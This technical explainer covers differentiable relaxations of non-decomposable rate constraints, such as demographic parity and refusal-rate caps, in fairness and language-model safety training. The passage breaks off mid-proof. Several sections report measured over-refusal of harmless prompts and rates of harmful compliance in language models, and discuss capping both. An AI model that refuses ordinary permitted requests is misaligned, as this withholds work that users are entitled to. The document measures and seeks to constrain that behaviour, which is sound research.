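# Differentiable relaxations of non-decomposable constraints in fairness and safety training

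## What is a non-decomposable constraint, and why can gradient descent not train on it directly?

In machine learning, a non-decomposable constraint is a requirement that applies to a set of predictions as a whole and cannot be split into separate requirements on individual examples. For example, a bank may want its loan model to approve men and women at equal rates, or a company may want its chatbot to refuse no more than 2% of harmless requests. Neither requirement determines what the model should do with any one applicant or request.

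Requirements of this sort also involve counting. Someone labels each decision yes or no, adds up the yeses and compares the total with a limit. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all modern neural networks, cannot work on counts. Engineers therefore train on a smooth function instead, called a surrogate or relaxation, but improving the surrogate does not always improve the count. Researchers working on fair classifiers encountered this problem in the 2010s, and people who train language models to be safe now face a version of it.

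### Rates

An indicator is a function equal to 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. Average an indicator over a stated set of cases and the result is a rate, the fraction of those cases in which the event happens. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use the name "rate constraints" for limits on such averages. Their simplest example is a classifier that must label at least 80% of its N training examples positive:

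(1/N) · Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) ≥ 0] ≥ 0.8

Here f(xⱼ) is the model's score for example j, and 1[…] equals 1 when the score is zero or higher and 0 otherwise. Many practical goals take this form. Besides fairness, the same paper covers recall (the share of actual positives that a model finds) and churn (the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one).

Demographic parity, the most common fairness goal, holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. This is the definition used in *fairret*, a software framework for fairness penalties (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023). With two groups, the demographic parity difference is one group's positive-prediction rate minus the other's, and zero means parity.

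For language models, the usual quantities are refusals and harmful answers. The refusal rate is the fraction of requests that a model declines, and the over-refusal rate is the fraction of harmless requests that it declines. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) computes the over-refusal rate by giving the model 913 harmless prompts, scoring each answer 1 if its opening closely resembles a stock refusal and 0 otherwise, and taking the mean.

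A low over-refusal rate does not imply a low rate of harmful output. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates on 21 openly downloadable models, most of them at least a year old by then. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B declined 11.12% of harmless prompts and produced unsafe content for 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B declined only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but produced unsafe content for 29.71% of the toxic ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%. The two rates were essentially uncorrelated across the 21 models (correlation −0.032), so a developer who wants both to be low has to limit both.

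### Why the gradient is zero

Suppose a model scores ten applicants, five from each of two groups, and accepts everyone whose score is above zero.

| Group | Scores | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −2 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| B | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The demographic parity difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the bank would like it to be close to zero.

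At each step, gradient descent computes how fast the training objective would change if a given parameter moved a little, and then moves that parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the objective. It does this for every parameter at once, but one is enough here. Let t be a parameter that adds the same amount to every score in group B. At t = 0 the difference is 0.6. At t = 0.1 the four scores of −0.5 have risen to −0.4, those applicants are still below zero, and the difference is still 0.6. At t = 0.49 they stand at −0.01, a hair from acceptance, and the difference is still 0.6. Just past t = 0.5 all four cross zero together. Group B's rate leaps from 20% to 100% and the difference falls from 0.6 to −0.2. In the other direction nothing happens until t = −2, where B's one successful applicant drops out and the difference becomes 0.8. (No value of t makes the difference zero, incidentally.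 The jump skips over it.)

Plotted against t, the difference looks like a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges. Gradient descent changes t by the slope times the learning rate, so t stays where it was, however unfair the model is. More generally, a rate is piecewise constant in the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. More data does not fix this. With a million applicants, the steps would be so small that the plot could look like a smooth curve, but the slope would still be zero at nearly every point.

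Refusals behave the same way when a chatbot always picks its most likely next word, because a small change in the parameters doesn't alter the answer unless it changes which word is most likely at some step. If the model samples its words at random instead, the probability of a refusal varies smoothly with the parameters.

### Why one example is not enough

The flatness comes from the indicator and would occur even with a single applicant. Non-decomposability is a separate difficulty that was familiar in information retrieval and medical screening before fairness researchers took it up. Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2014), in *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions*, define a loss as non-decomposable when the loss on a set of points is not the sum of the losses on the individual points. Their standard examples include precision at k and the F-measure.

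Precision at k ranks all items by score and counts the true positives among the top k. Whether an item belongs to the top k depends on the scores of all the others, so no item has a loss of its own. The F-measure combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are positive. Eban, Schain and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives*, write it as a ratio of counts, which in its commonest version is

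F₁ = 2·TP / (P + TP + FP)

where P is the number of positives in the data, TP the number the model catches and FP the number of false alarms. Take a spam filter that catches 8 of 10 spam messages. Its first false alarm lowers F₁ from 0.889 to 0.842. If the filter has already raised 20 false alarms, one more lowers F₁ from 0.421 to 0.410. The mistake is the same and costs less than a quarter as much, so no fixed penalty per mistake can add up to F₁. Working with such losses directly is also slow. A survey, *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022), notes that a single gradient update generally costs an amount of computation proportional to the square of the number of training examples.

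A refusal rate decomposes because it is a plain average, with each harmless request contributing its own 0 or 1, but a cap on that rate does not. If a company allows refusals on at most 2% of 1,000 harmless requests, 20 refusals are acceptable and 21 are not, but the violation can't be attributed to any one of the 21. In the ten-score example, the demographic parity difference is also a sum over applicants, since each acceptance in group A adds 0.2 and each acceptance in group B subtracts 0.2. But whether that sum lies within, say, 0.1 of zero depends on all ten applicants at once. Limits on ratios of rates don't decompose either, and neither do limits on quantiles. Requiring 95% of answers to score below some level of harm, for example, caps the share of answers at or above that level at 5%.

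### Why small batches mislead

Neural networks train on batches, small random portions of the data, because using the full set at every step would take too much computation. This does little harm with an ordinary loss, because the batch average is noisy but right on average. The size of a gap between groups, however, can be wrong even on average when it is estimated from batches.

With four members of a group in a batch, the group's rate moves in steps of 25 percentage points, so a batch holding four of the five applicants from group A can show a rate of 75% or 100%, but never the true 80%. Over many batches, these errors cancel for the signed difference between the groups' rates, but not for the absolute difference, which matters when training penalises the size of the gap regardless of its direction. If a batch holds one applicant from each group in the example, there are 25 possible pairs.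 In 16 the model accepts the applicant from A and rejects the one from B, in 1 it does the reverse, and in 8 it treats both alike. The signed difference averages (16 − 1)/25 = 0.6, which is the true gap, but the absolute difference averages (16 + 1)/25 = 0.68.

That overstatement is modest because the true gap is large, but it becomes serious as the model gets fairer. If both groups have a true rate of 50% and every batch holds four members of each, the absolute difference between the batch rates averages about 0.27, even though the true difference is 0. With 64 members of each group per batch, the average is still about 0.07. A penalty on this difference therefore keeps adjusting the model even after the true gap has reached zero.

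*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves the general result from Jensen's inequality, which for the absolute value means that the average of |x| is never smaller than the absolute value of the average of x. The paper also shows that the measured variance of rates across groups exceeds the true variance, in expectation, by exactly the average sampling variance of the group rates. This excess is larger when groups are small, and small groups are common. In the Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people.

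Buyl and colleagues tested how large a batch has to be. Using one unfair classifier and 39,133 test examples, they computed a smoothed version of the largest gap between a group's rate and the overall rate at different batch sizes. The estimates from small batches were too high, and at very small sizes they were "mostly meaningless" because some groups did not appear in every batch. The mean came close to the full-set value from about 1,024 examples per batch. They trained with batches of 4,096.

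Enforcing parity inside each batch is no way out either, at least not in general. Suppose one batch has 90 people from A and 10 from B, and the model accepts 80% of each. Another has 10 from A and 90 from B, and the model accepts 20% of each. Both batches are perfectly fair. Together they give A a rate of 74% and B a rate of 26%. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, work out how bad this can get when the statistic is a group average, such as the mean prediction. If every batch keeps the gap within ε, the gap over all batches is at most

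ε + Δ·R·(1/p + 1/(1 − p))

where p is one group's overall share of the data, Δ is the furthest that share strays from p in any batch, and R is the largest absolute group average in any batch. Keeping the mix of groups constant makes Δ zero and removes the extra term. The same authors warn that with small batches a limit on each one can restrict the model too much, even when the mix is constant.

### How a limit enters training

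The constrained problem is to minimise loss(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε, where θ is all the model's parameters, g(θ) is the rate in question and ε is its limit.

The easy way to handle this is to choose a fixed penalty weight c and minimise loss(θ) + c·g(θ). Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement, which seems right. The weight c fixes a trade-off between the loss and the rate, but nobody knows beforehand what level of the rate a given c will lead to. In one experiment they reproduce, using a penalty to halve a network's parameter count took seven full training runs.

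The alternative is to let the weight adjust itself. The Lagrangian puts the limit into the objective,

L(θ, λ) = loss(θ) + λ·(g(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

and the weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two moves. It measures the rate and updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g(θ) − ε))

where η is a step size. Then it holds λ fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on θ to lower L. While the rate is over its limit, λ grows and the violation weighs more heavily in the objective. Once the rate is under its limit, λ shrinks and the loss takes over again.

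Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trains a small model that reads images and text in this manner, with one limit of 10% on harmful assistance and another of 10% on over-refusal, each with its own multiplier. The step size is 0.5. A measured over-refusal rate of 14% therefore raises that multiplier by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 at the next update, and a rate of 6% lowers it by the same amount. (Han smooths the measurement over recent batches and stops the multiplier at 10.)

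The multiplier removes much of the non-decomposability. While λ is fixed, λ·g(θ) is again a sum over examples, and the cap on refusals becomes a penalty for each refusal. But the multiplier does not fix the flatness. In the ten-score example, with a limit of 0.1 on the difference, λ would rise by 0.5η at every update without end, and the constraint would contribute λ times zero to the update of t. For the gradient step, training therefore replaces the indicator's jump with a surrogate, a function with a usable slope, typically a ramp or an S-shaped curve.

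### Four ways to miss the limit

A model trained this way can have acceptable training metrics and still violate the constraint. This can happen for four distinct reasons, and fixing one generally does not fix the others.

The surrogate gap is the difference between the surrogate's value and the value of the property it replaces, on the same data. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a 51% probability of repaying a loan and everyone in the other group 49%. A surrogate that compares average probabilities gives a difference of 0.02, but if the bank approves everyone above 50%, the approval rates differ by 1. A surrogate can also overstate the violation. Cotter and colleagues warn that optimising relaxed constraints may violate the original ones, or may constrain the model more than necessary and reduce its accuracy.

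Measurement error is the difference between what an automatic judge reports and what is true of the model's output. It remains even without smoothing. Han used an open model as the scorer, and on one set of answers its mean refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled refusal rate was 0.02. With a limit of 0.10 and a step size of 0.5, the score of 0.18 raises the multiplier by 0.04, whereas the true rate would lower it by 0.04. Judges also disagree, more about harm than about refusal. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the judges put over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, but harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%. A 0.5% cap on harmful compliance would be met according to one judge and violated according to the other. A judge can also be the wrong tool for the quantity being measured. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared a safety classifier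 with a search for stock refusal phrases, and for fine-tuned models the classifier usually gave the lower figure for over-refusal, as expected, since a refusal is safe content.

Incomplete optimisation means that training stops, or cycles, before it reaches a model that meets the limit even on the training data and by the training measure. Ramirez and colleagues give a toy example. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, and the answer is 30°. But cos x + λ·sin x, where λ is the multiplier on the constraint, is concave over this range, so its minimum is always at one end: at 90° when λ is below 1, and at 0° when λ is above 1. At 90° the constraint is violated, so λ rises past 1. At 0° the constraint is met with room to spare, so λ falls back. If each round minimises fully over x, the solution therefore jumps between the two ends. No fixed λ gives 30°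 either. Ramirez and colleagues reached it by damping the updates of the multiplier. Neural networks are non-convex in the same sense as this example, and Cotter and colleagues point out that with such models the method of multipliers may never converge and may oscillate between solutions.

Failure to generalise is the last of the four. A limit that holds on the training data need not hold on new data, and Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, tell practitioners to expect a slight violation even when the new data come from the same source. One reason is that the model has fitted the constraint to its training examples, much as it fits the labels. Another is that constrained training tends to leave a model right at its limit, where sampling noise alone will put it on the wrong side in roughly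 half of all fresh samples. Even a slight violation may matter when the limit is set by law. The underlying problem is that the real requirement concerns an average over a population that nobody can observe in full. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, therefore define success as ensuring that, given enough samples, each constrained average exceeds its limit by no more than a small tolerance, with high probability.

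## Which smooth functions replace the hard constraint, and what does each guarantee?

A surrogate φ(z) replaces the indicator 1[z > 0], where z is the model's score, so the average of φ over a group replaces the group's true rate. Most popular choices of φ guarantee nothing about the true rate, and the guarantees that do exist hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### The common surrogates

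The best-known fairness surrogate is linear. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted classifiers to satisfy the "80% rule" of US employment practice, under which one group's acceptance rate must be at least 80% of the other's. That rule is non-convex in the model's parameters and, being about rates, flat almost everywhere. They therefore put a limit on a covariance:

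|(1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) · d(xᵢ)| ≤ c

Here sᵢ is 1 or 0 according to the person's group, s̄ is the average of the sᵢ, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary. For linear classifiers this constraint is convex, so standard solvers handle it easily. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) notes that the covariance is the difference between the two groups' average scores, multiplied by both groups' shares of the data. The method therefore amounts to choosing φ(z) = z.

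Other surrogates are nonlinear. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, use the hinge, max(0, 1 + z), and also list an exponential, e^z. The ramp, min(1, max(0, z + ½)), rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Goh and colleagues trained fair classifiers with a ramp in 2016. Khatti and colleagues smooth its corners by replacing each max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)) for a small positive μ.

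The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) credit Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) with using the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, −ln σ(−z) = ln(1 + e^z), as fairness surrogates. Yao and colleagues add a steepness parameter w, giving σ(wz), which approaches the indicator as w grows. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) also use the log-sigmoid, which they call a cross-entropy proxy, in the tool for training decision trees that they describe in *FairGBM*.

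The ten scores from the previous section show how much these functions can differ. Group A has four scores of 0.5 and one of −2, and group B has four of −0.5 and one of 2.

| Function | φ(z) | Average, A | Average, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (the truth) | 1[z > 0] | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Linear | z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + z) | 1.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Log-sigmoid | ln(1 + e^z) | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0 |
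| Exponential | e^z | 1.346 | 1.963 | −0.617 |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, z + ½)) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 1 | σ(z) | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.044 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 10 | σ(10z) | 0.795 | 0.205 | 0.589 |

The linear difference is zero because A's one score of −2 cancels its four scores of 0.5, and the same happens in B with the signs flipped. The log-sigmoid difference is also zero. Because ln(1 + e^z) − ln(1 + e^−z) = z, it is always half the linear difference when one group's scores are the other's with the signs flipped. The exponential difference is worse because it has almost the right size but the wrong sign. Training to bring it to zero would push group B's scores down.

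The ramp gives exactly the right difference, but only because no score lies strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. If the eight scores of ±0.5 were ±0.4, every decision would stay the same, but the ramp difference would fall to 0.44.

The linear surrogate has two further defects. Dividing every score by ten changes no decision but makes the linear difference ten times smaller, so the limit c does not correspond to any fixed number of percentage points. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that adding a constant to every score can change who gets accepted without changing the linear difference.

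Equal acceptance rates don't in general make the covariance approximately zero, even in a large enough sample, although Zafar and colleagues supported their proxy with that claim. Zhang and colleagues give one dataset in which the true difference is 0 and the linear one is 0.5, and another in which the linear difference is 0 and the true one is 0.25.

Donini and colleagues proved in 2018 that the linear difference is close to the true difference if, within each group, the scores are on average close to their own signs (+1 or −1). Lohaus and colleagues object that this condition is non-convex, so training doesn't impose it and engineers can only check it after training. The objection seems decisive, because by then they can count the acceptances directly and don't need the theorem.

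### Bounding a single rate

A limit on one rate, such as a refusal rate, is an easier target than a difference. A majorizer is a surrogate that is never below the indicator, so 1[z > 0] ≤ φ(z) for every z. If training keeps the average of a majorizer at or below α, the true rate is also at or below α:

(1/n) · Σᵢ 1[zᵢ > 0] ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ φ(zᵢ), since the inequality holds for each i,

(1/n) · Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) ≤ α, since training enforces it.

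*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies this argument to fine-tuning language models. The argument requires no assumptions about the model or the data.

The hinge and the exponential are majorizers. The sigmoid is not, because it is barely above ½ for a score just above zero. The ramp in the table is not one either, but shifting it to min(1, max(0, 1 + z)) makes it one. Cruz and colleagues describe the log-sigmoid as an upper bound on the step, but with natural logarithms it is only 0.69 at a score of zero and does not reach 1 until a score of about 0.54. A model could refuse every request, each with a score of 0.1, and have a log-sigmoid average of 0.74 although its refusal rate is 1. Dividing the log-sigmoid by ln 2 makes it a majorizer.

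A majorizer is often much stricter than the constraint it replaces. Under the earlier cap of 20 refusals in 1,000 harmless requests, where a positive score means a refusal, the hinge values φ may add up to at most 20. A single refusal with a score of 19 reaches that limit. Requests that the model answers can also count toward it. If the model answers all 1,000 requests, each with a score of −0.9, then each contributes 0.1 and the total is 100, five times the limit.

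The proof also covers only the examples in the sample. In *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove that if the constraint is smooth and a model is exactly at its limit on the sample, the probability that it violates the limit in the population approaches one half as the sample grows. Because a majorizer overestimates the constrained rate, the true rate may still stay under its limit, but the proof does not guarantee this. The simplest fix they discuss is a fixed safety margin, which tightens the limit by the same amount for every model. Because that is usually too cautious, they also consider a margin equal to a multiple of the standard error, which varies between models.

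### The least cautious convex majorizer

The exponential majorizer has a convenient interpretation. Requiring the average of e^(βz) to be at most α, for some β > 0, is the same as requiring

(1/β) · ln[(1/n) · Σᵢ e^(βzᵢ)] ≤ (1/β) · ln α

and the left side is a quantity known in finance as the entropic risk. It lies between the average and the maximum of the zᵢ, closer to the average when β is small and closer to the maximum when β is large. Entesari and Fazlyab point out this connection, though for their main experiments they use a hinge, max(0, 1 + βz).

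The hinge is the better choice if the aim is to waste as little of the allowance as possible. Any convex majorizer φ is nonnegative and is at least 1 at zero. Because it is convex, it also never falls below its tangent at zero, so φ(z) ≥ max(0, 1 + βz), where β is the slope of that tangent. Every convex majorizer therefore lies on or above some hinge, and the least cautious option is the hinge with the best β.

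Choosing the best β leads to another quantity from finance. Write t = −1/β and divide the hinge constraint by αβ. The condition becomes

t + (1/(αn)) · Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ − t) ≤ 0 for some t.

The smallest value of the left side over all t is the conditional value at risk at level α, which is the average of z over the worst fraction α of cases. A cap on a rate is the sample version of a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad event rather than average badness. Conditional value at risk is usually said to give the tightest convex bound on a chance constraint (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006), meaning the tightest among bounds that average a convex function of the score.

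The choice of function can determine whether a model satisfies the constraint. Suppose the cap is 5% of 1,000 cases, which allows 50 violations, and only one case has a positive score, 0.5. With β = 10, the exponential of that score is e⁵ ≈ 148, so this case alone adds about 0.148 to the average and breaks the 5% limit. Conditional value at risk requires the worst 50 cases to average zero or less, so it allows the violation if the other 49 average about −0.01 or below.

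A convex surrogate makes the problem easy to solve when the score is linear in the parameters, but a neural network's score is not convex in its parameters, so the problem is hard even with a convex surrogate. An engineer training a neural network may as well consider a tighter, non-convex majorizer such as the shifted ramp.

### Bounding a difference of rates

Majorizers do not work directly for demographic parity. Showing that A's rate minus B's is small requires an upper bound on A's rate and a lower bound on B's. Subtracting one upper bound from another does not bound the difference between the rates. The exponential in the table is a majorizer, and its averages of 1.346 and 1.963 are above the true rates of 0.8 and 0.2, but the difference between the averages has the wrong sign. The constraints in *FairGBM* are differences of this kind, so the function Cruz and colleagues chose would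 not bound the gap between groups even with the ln 2 correction.

Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and used a pair of functions. The convex hinge, max(0, 1 + z), bounds the indicator from above, and the concave function min(z, 1) bounds it from below. Since parity has to hold in both directions, the method needs two constraints:

(average of max(0, 1 + z) in A) − (average of min(z, 1) in B) ≤ c₁

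(average of min(z, 1) in A) − (average of max(0, 1 + z) in B) ≥ −c₂

On the ten scores, the first left side is 1.2 − (−0.2) = 1.4 and the second is 0 − 1.0 = −1.0, so the true difference lies between −1.0 and 1.4. These bounds are correct but add no information, because every difference of rates lies between −1 and 1.

The two functions are at least 1 apart for every value of z, so with two groups the upper and lower bounds on the difference are at least 2 apart. If c₁ and c₂ are both below 1, no model can satisfy both constraints, however good its scores are.

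Before applying these bounds, Zhang and colleagues adjust the limits using D, the largest parity difference that any classifier could produce from the available features. For the hinge pair, the adjustment is 1 − D on each side, or 0.033 on the Adult income data, where D is 0.967. The remaining gap between the bounds is at least 2D, and the two constraints can hold together only if c₁ + c₂ ≥ 2D. If the limits are equal, each must be at least D, which every classifier meets without any constraint. A limit of 5% on Adult would have no solution. By varying c₁ and c₂, Zhang and colleagues did train classifiers on Adult with smaller measured differences than two of Zafar's methods produced, but the guarantee cannot explain why those classifiers were fair.

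Lohaus and colleagues found the same thing numerically. Using the hinge pair, they searched for limits that some linear classifier could satisfy on a small two-dimensional dataset. When the limits on both sides were equal, no classifier could satisfy them until they passed about 1.13. When one limit was 0, the other had to pass about 1.95. A parity difference can't exceed 1, so any limit loose enough to have a solution didn't rule out any possible parity difference.

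Bounded surrogates avoid this problem because they can be close to the indicator on both sides of the threshold. If a steep sigmoid gives every person a value within γ of either 0 or 1, each value differs from the indicator by at most γ, so each group's average is off by at most γ. The difference between two groups' averages is then off by at most 2γ, so if the surrogate difference is at most ε in size, the true difference is at most ε + 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state this theorem with ε + γ, which is slightly too small. On the ten scores at steepness 10, ε is 0.589 and γ is 0.007, so their bound would be 0.596, but the true difference is 0.600. The bound with 2γ is 0.603.

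The weak point is the assumption about γ, which depends on where the scores end up. For γ to be as low as 0.01, the steepness times the smallest absolute score must be at least 4.6. A single applicant at the threshold raises γ to ½, which makes the bound useless as stated. A few such applicants matter little in a large group, since each adds at most 0.0005 to the error for a group of 1,000, but a model with many borderline cases has no useful guarantee. The constraint on the surrogate difference does not keep applicants away from the threshold. Raising the steepness shrinks γ but degrades the gradients somewhat.

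### What calibration theory covers

Ordinary classifiers have relied on surrogates for decades. They minimise a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, in place of the error rate, and this works well enough that people sometimes assume surrogates for constraints must be equally safe. The standard justification is a 2006 theory by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every classifier f and every distribution of data,

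ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_L(f) − R_L*

where R(f) is the error rate of f, R* is the lowest achievable error rate, R_L(f) and R_L* are the corresponding values of the surrogate loss, and ψ is an increasing function that is zero only at zero. Driving the surrogate loss to its minimum therefore drives the error rate to its minimum. For the logistic loss, a classifier within δ of the lowest possible loss is within √(2δ) of the lowest possible error rate, so a δ of 0.005 means an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the best.

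This statement is about minima, whereas a constraint requires a quantity to be under a limit at a model that training has chosen mainly for other reasons. The logistic and exponential losses are both calibrated, yet the two curves gave differences of 0 and −0.617 on the ten scores. R* and R_L* are also minima over all possible classifiers. A constraint rules out many of these, and among the rest, the one with the lowest surrogate loss need not have the lowest error rate.

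*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) addresses part of this by proving inequalities of the same kind for restricted classes of models. The inequalities include extra terms that measure how far the restricted class falls short of the best possible prediction at each point, so the guarantee weakens as this shortfall grows. However, the restriction is on the form of the model, and the inequalities do not include a limit on a rate.

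Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. They study an objective that adds a fairness penalty with a fixed weight λ to the classification loss, and ask when minimising a smooth version of it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original. They explain that the older theory does not transfer directly because this objective is a difference of two risks. For demographic parity, they give conditions on the slopes of the surrogates at a score of zero. The main new condition is that the gap between the slopes for the two classes must be the same for the accuracy surrogate and the fairness surrogate (the classes are positive and negative labels for accuracy, and the two groups for fairness). This condition mostly sets the relative scale of the surrogates, since doubling the fairness surrogate has the same effect as doubling λ.

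Surprisingly, the logistic loss with Zafar's linear covariance passes. Consider people with features x. Let η be the probability that their true label is positive, q the probability that they belong to the first group, and π that group's share of the population. The ideal rule for a given λ accepts them when

S = η − λ · (q − π)

is above ½. The smooth objective for the same people is ln(1 + e^z) − S·z. Its slope is σ(z) − S, so the best score satisfies σ(z) = S, and that score is positive exactly when S is above ½. The linear surrogate is a poor measure of unfairness, as the ten scores show, yet as a penalty it can lead to the right decisions.

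It does so only if S lies between 0 and 1 for everyone. For people with a 5% chance of a positive label who are 20 percentage points more likely than average to belong to the first group, S is negative once λ exceeds 0.25, and the objective keeps falling as their score goes to minus infinity. In a simulation where the largest safe weight was 1.18, Song and colleagues found that the excess risk stayed small below that weight and rose steeply above it. They had to bound each simulated feature because otherwise the largest safe weight would have been zero.

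The result also assumes that training can reach the minimum over all functions, and it holds for a fixed penalty weight λ, so engineers who must meet a specific limit still have to search for the right λ. Song and colleagues trained a classifier on 150,000 credit records and measured the gap in true-positive rates between borrowers under 25 and older ones. The gap was 0.127 without a penalty. It fell as λ increased, then grew again, presumably because the penalty acts on the signed difference and so keeps shifting the rates in the same direction after they are equal. Finding a λ that keeps the gap below 5% therefore still requires measuring the gap from the classifier's actual decisions at each candidate value.

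## How can a model satisfy the relaxed fairness constraint and still be unfair?

A relaxed fairness constraint limits an average of scores, so a model can satisfy it by changing that average without changing many of its decisions. In 2020 Lohaus and colleagues showed how unfair a model can be while satisfying a constraint relaxed with the linear surrogate, using artificial data and six real datasets.

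The artificial dataset has 600 points in a plane, half from each of two groups. A linear classifier trained with no fairness constraint accepts the two groups at rates that differ by 0.19. Holding the linear surrogate at exactly zero makes the groups' average scores equal, but their acceptance rates still differ by 0.17, about a tenth less than without the constraint.

### Why the linear surrogate ignores the intercept

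Write a classifier's score as g(x) + b, where the intercept b is a constant added to everyone's score. The linear surrogate is the difference between the groups' average scores, so

(average of g + b in A) − (average of g + b in B) = (average of g in A) − (average of g in B)

and b cancels. It also cancels in Zafar's covariance, because the weights sᵢ − s̄ add up to zero. But b decides how many people score above zero, and the groups' acceptance rates usually respond to it differently.

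If we add 0.6 to each of the ten scores from the earlier example, Group A has four scores of 1.1 and one of −1.4, so the model still accepts four of five. Group B has four scores of 0.1 and one of 2.6, so the model now accepts all five. Both groups' averages rise from 0 to 0.6, so the surrogate stays at 0, but the true difference in acceptance rates changes from 0.6 to −0.2.

For a linear classifier in a plane, a surrogate of zero means that the decision boundary is parallel to the line joining the two groups' average positions. The constraint does not fix where the boundary lies, and moving it can change which group is favoured. The size of this effect can be calculated from the distributions Lohaus and colleagues used to generate their artificial data, assuming an even mixture for one group's positive examples. As the boundary slides across the plane, the surrogate stays at zero, but the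 gap in acceptance rates runs from about 0.21 in favour of one group to about 0.16 in favour of the other. Some positions in between give equal rates, but the constraint does not steer training toward them, because only the accuracy loss depends on the boundary's position.

In 2017, Zafar and colleagues proposed another surrogate, min(0, z), which does respond to the intercept. On the ten scores, it gives a difference of 0 before the shift, when the true difference is 0.6, and −0.28 after it, when the true difference is −0.2. Lohaus and colleagues found it closer to the true difference than the linear surrogate, though still far off for classifiers that don't treat everyone alike. This surrogate also makes the constraint non-convex, so solvers may miss the best solution.

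### Why flexible models escape the constraint

The intercept is a problem even for the simplest classifier. Flexible models have another way to satisfy the relaxed constraint and still be unfair, which Lohaus and colleagues demonstrated on 1,000 people from the Adult income data. Their classifier scores a person by a weighted sum of similarities to people in the training set. With a linear kernel as the similarity measure, this is an ordinary linear classifier. With an rbf kernel, similarity fades with distance, so the model can raise or lower scores in one small region while barely changing the rest.

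They trained the rbf version many times, varying the fairness limit τ on the linear surrogate and the weight β of a penalty that keeps the model simple. When β was small, tightening τ had no visible effect on the parity difference in the test data. Tightening τ helped only when β was large enough to force a simpler model.

They explain that a flexible model satisfies the surrogate by changing its margins (the distances of scores from the threshold) for a few selected people. Suppose each group has 1,000 members and A's average score is 0.5 higher than B's. The model can take ten members of B whom it already accepts with a score of 1 and raise their scores to 51. This adds 10 × 50/1,000 = 0.5 to B's average, which reduces the surrogate to zero without changing anyone's decision.

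The accuracy loss does little to prevent this. These experiments used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f), where f is the score and y is the true label, +1 or −1. If the ten people have positive labels, their loss is zero at a score of 1 and still zero at 51. Only the β penalty discourages the extreme scores, which explains why β ended up controlling fairness.

With the RBF kernel and the full training set of 10,000 people, the linear constraint cut the surrogate on Adult test data from 0.52 to 0.02, but the true difference fell only from 0.21 to 0.20.

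Using a simpler model does not always solve the problem. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the experiment represented each photograph by 38 yes-or-no descriptions such as "black hair". The linear kernel with the linear constraint reduced the difference only from 0.25 to 0.21. On Adult, the linear kernel reached a difference of zero, but its error rate was 24%, the same as that of a classifier that gives everybody the same answer.

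### SearchFair

The remedy that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, still uses a crude surrogate to push the model in the right direction, but it counts actual decisions to determine when to stop. It minimises

L(f) + λ·R(f) + β·‖f‖²

where L is the average hinge loss, R is a convex approximation of the signed parity difference and ‖f‖² measures the size of the model. Because R has no absolute value around it, raising λ keeps pushing in one direction. A model that favours group A at λ = 0 will typically favour group B at λ = 1. If the true difference changes continuously in between, it must be exactly zero for some λ.

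That continuity needs a proof, since a rate is flat almost everywhere in the model's parameters and jumps elsewhere. The argument has two steps. First, the trained model itself moves continuously. The penalty β·‖f‖² makes the objective strongly convex, so each λ has a single best model f_λ. For any two values λ and λ′,

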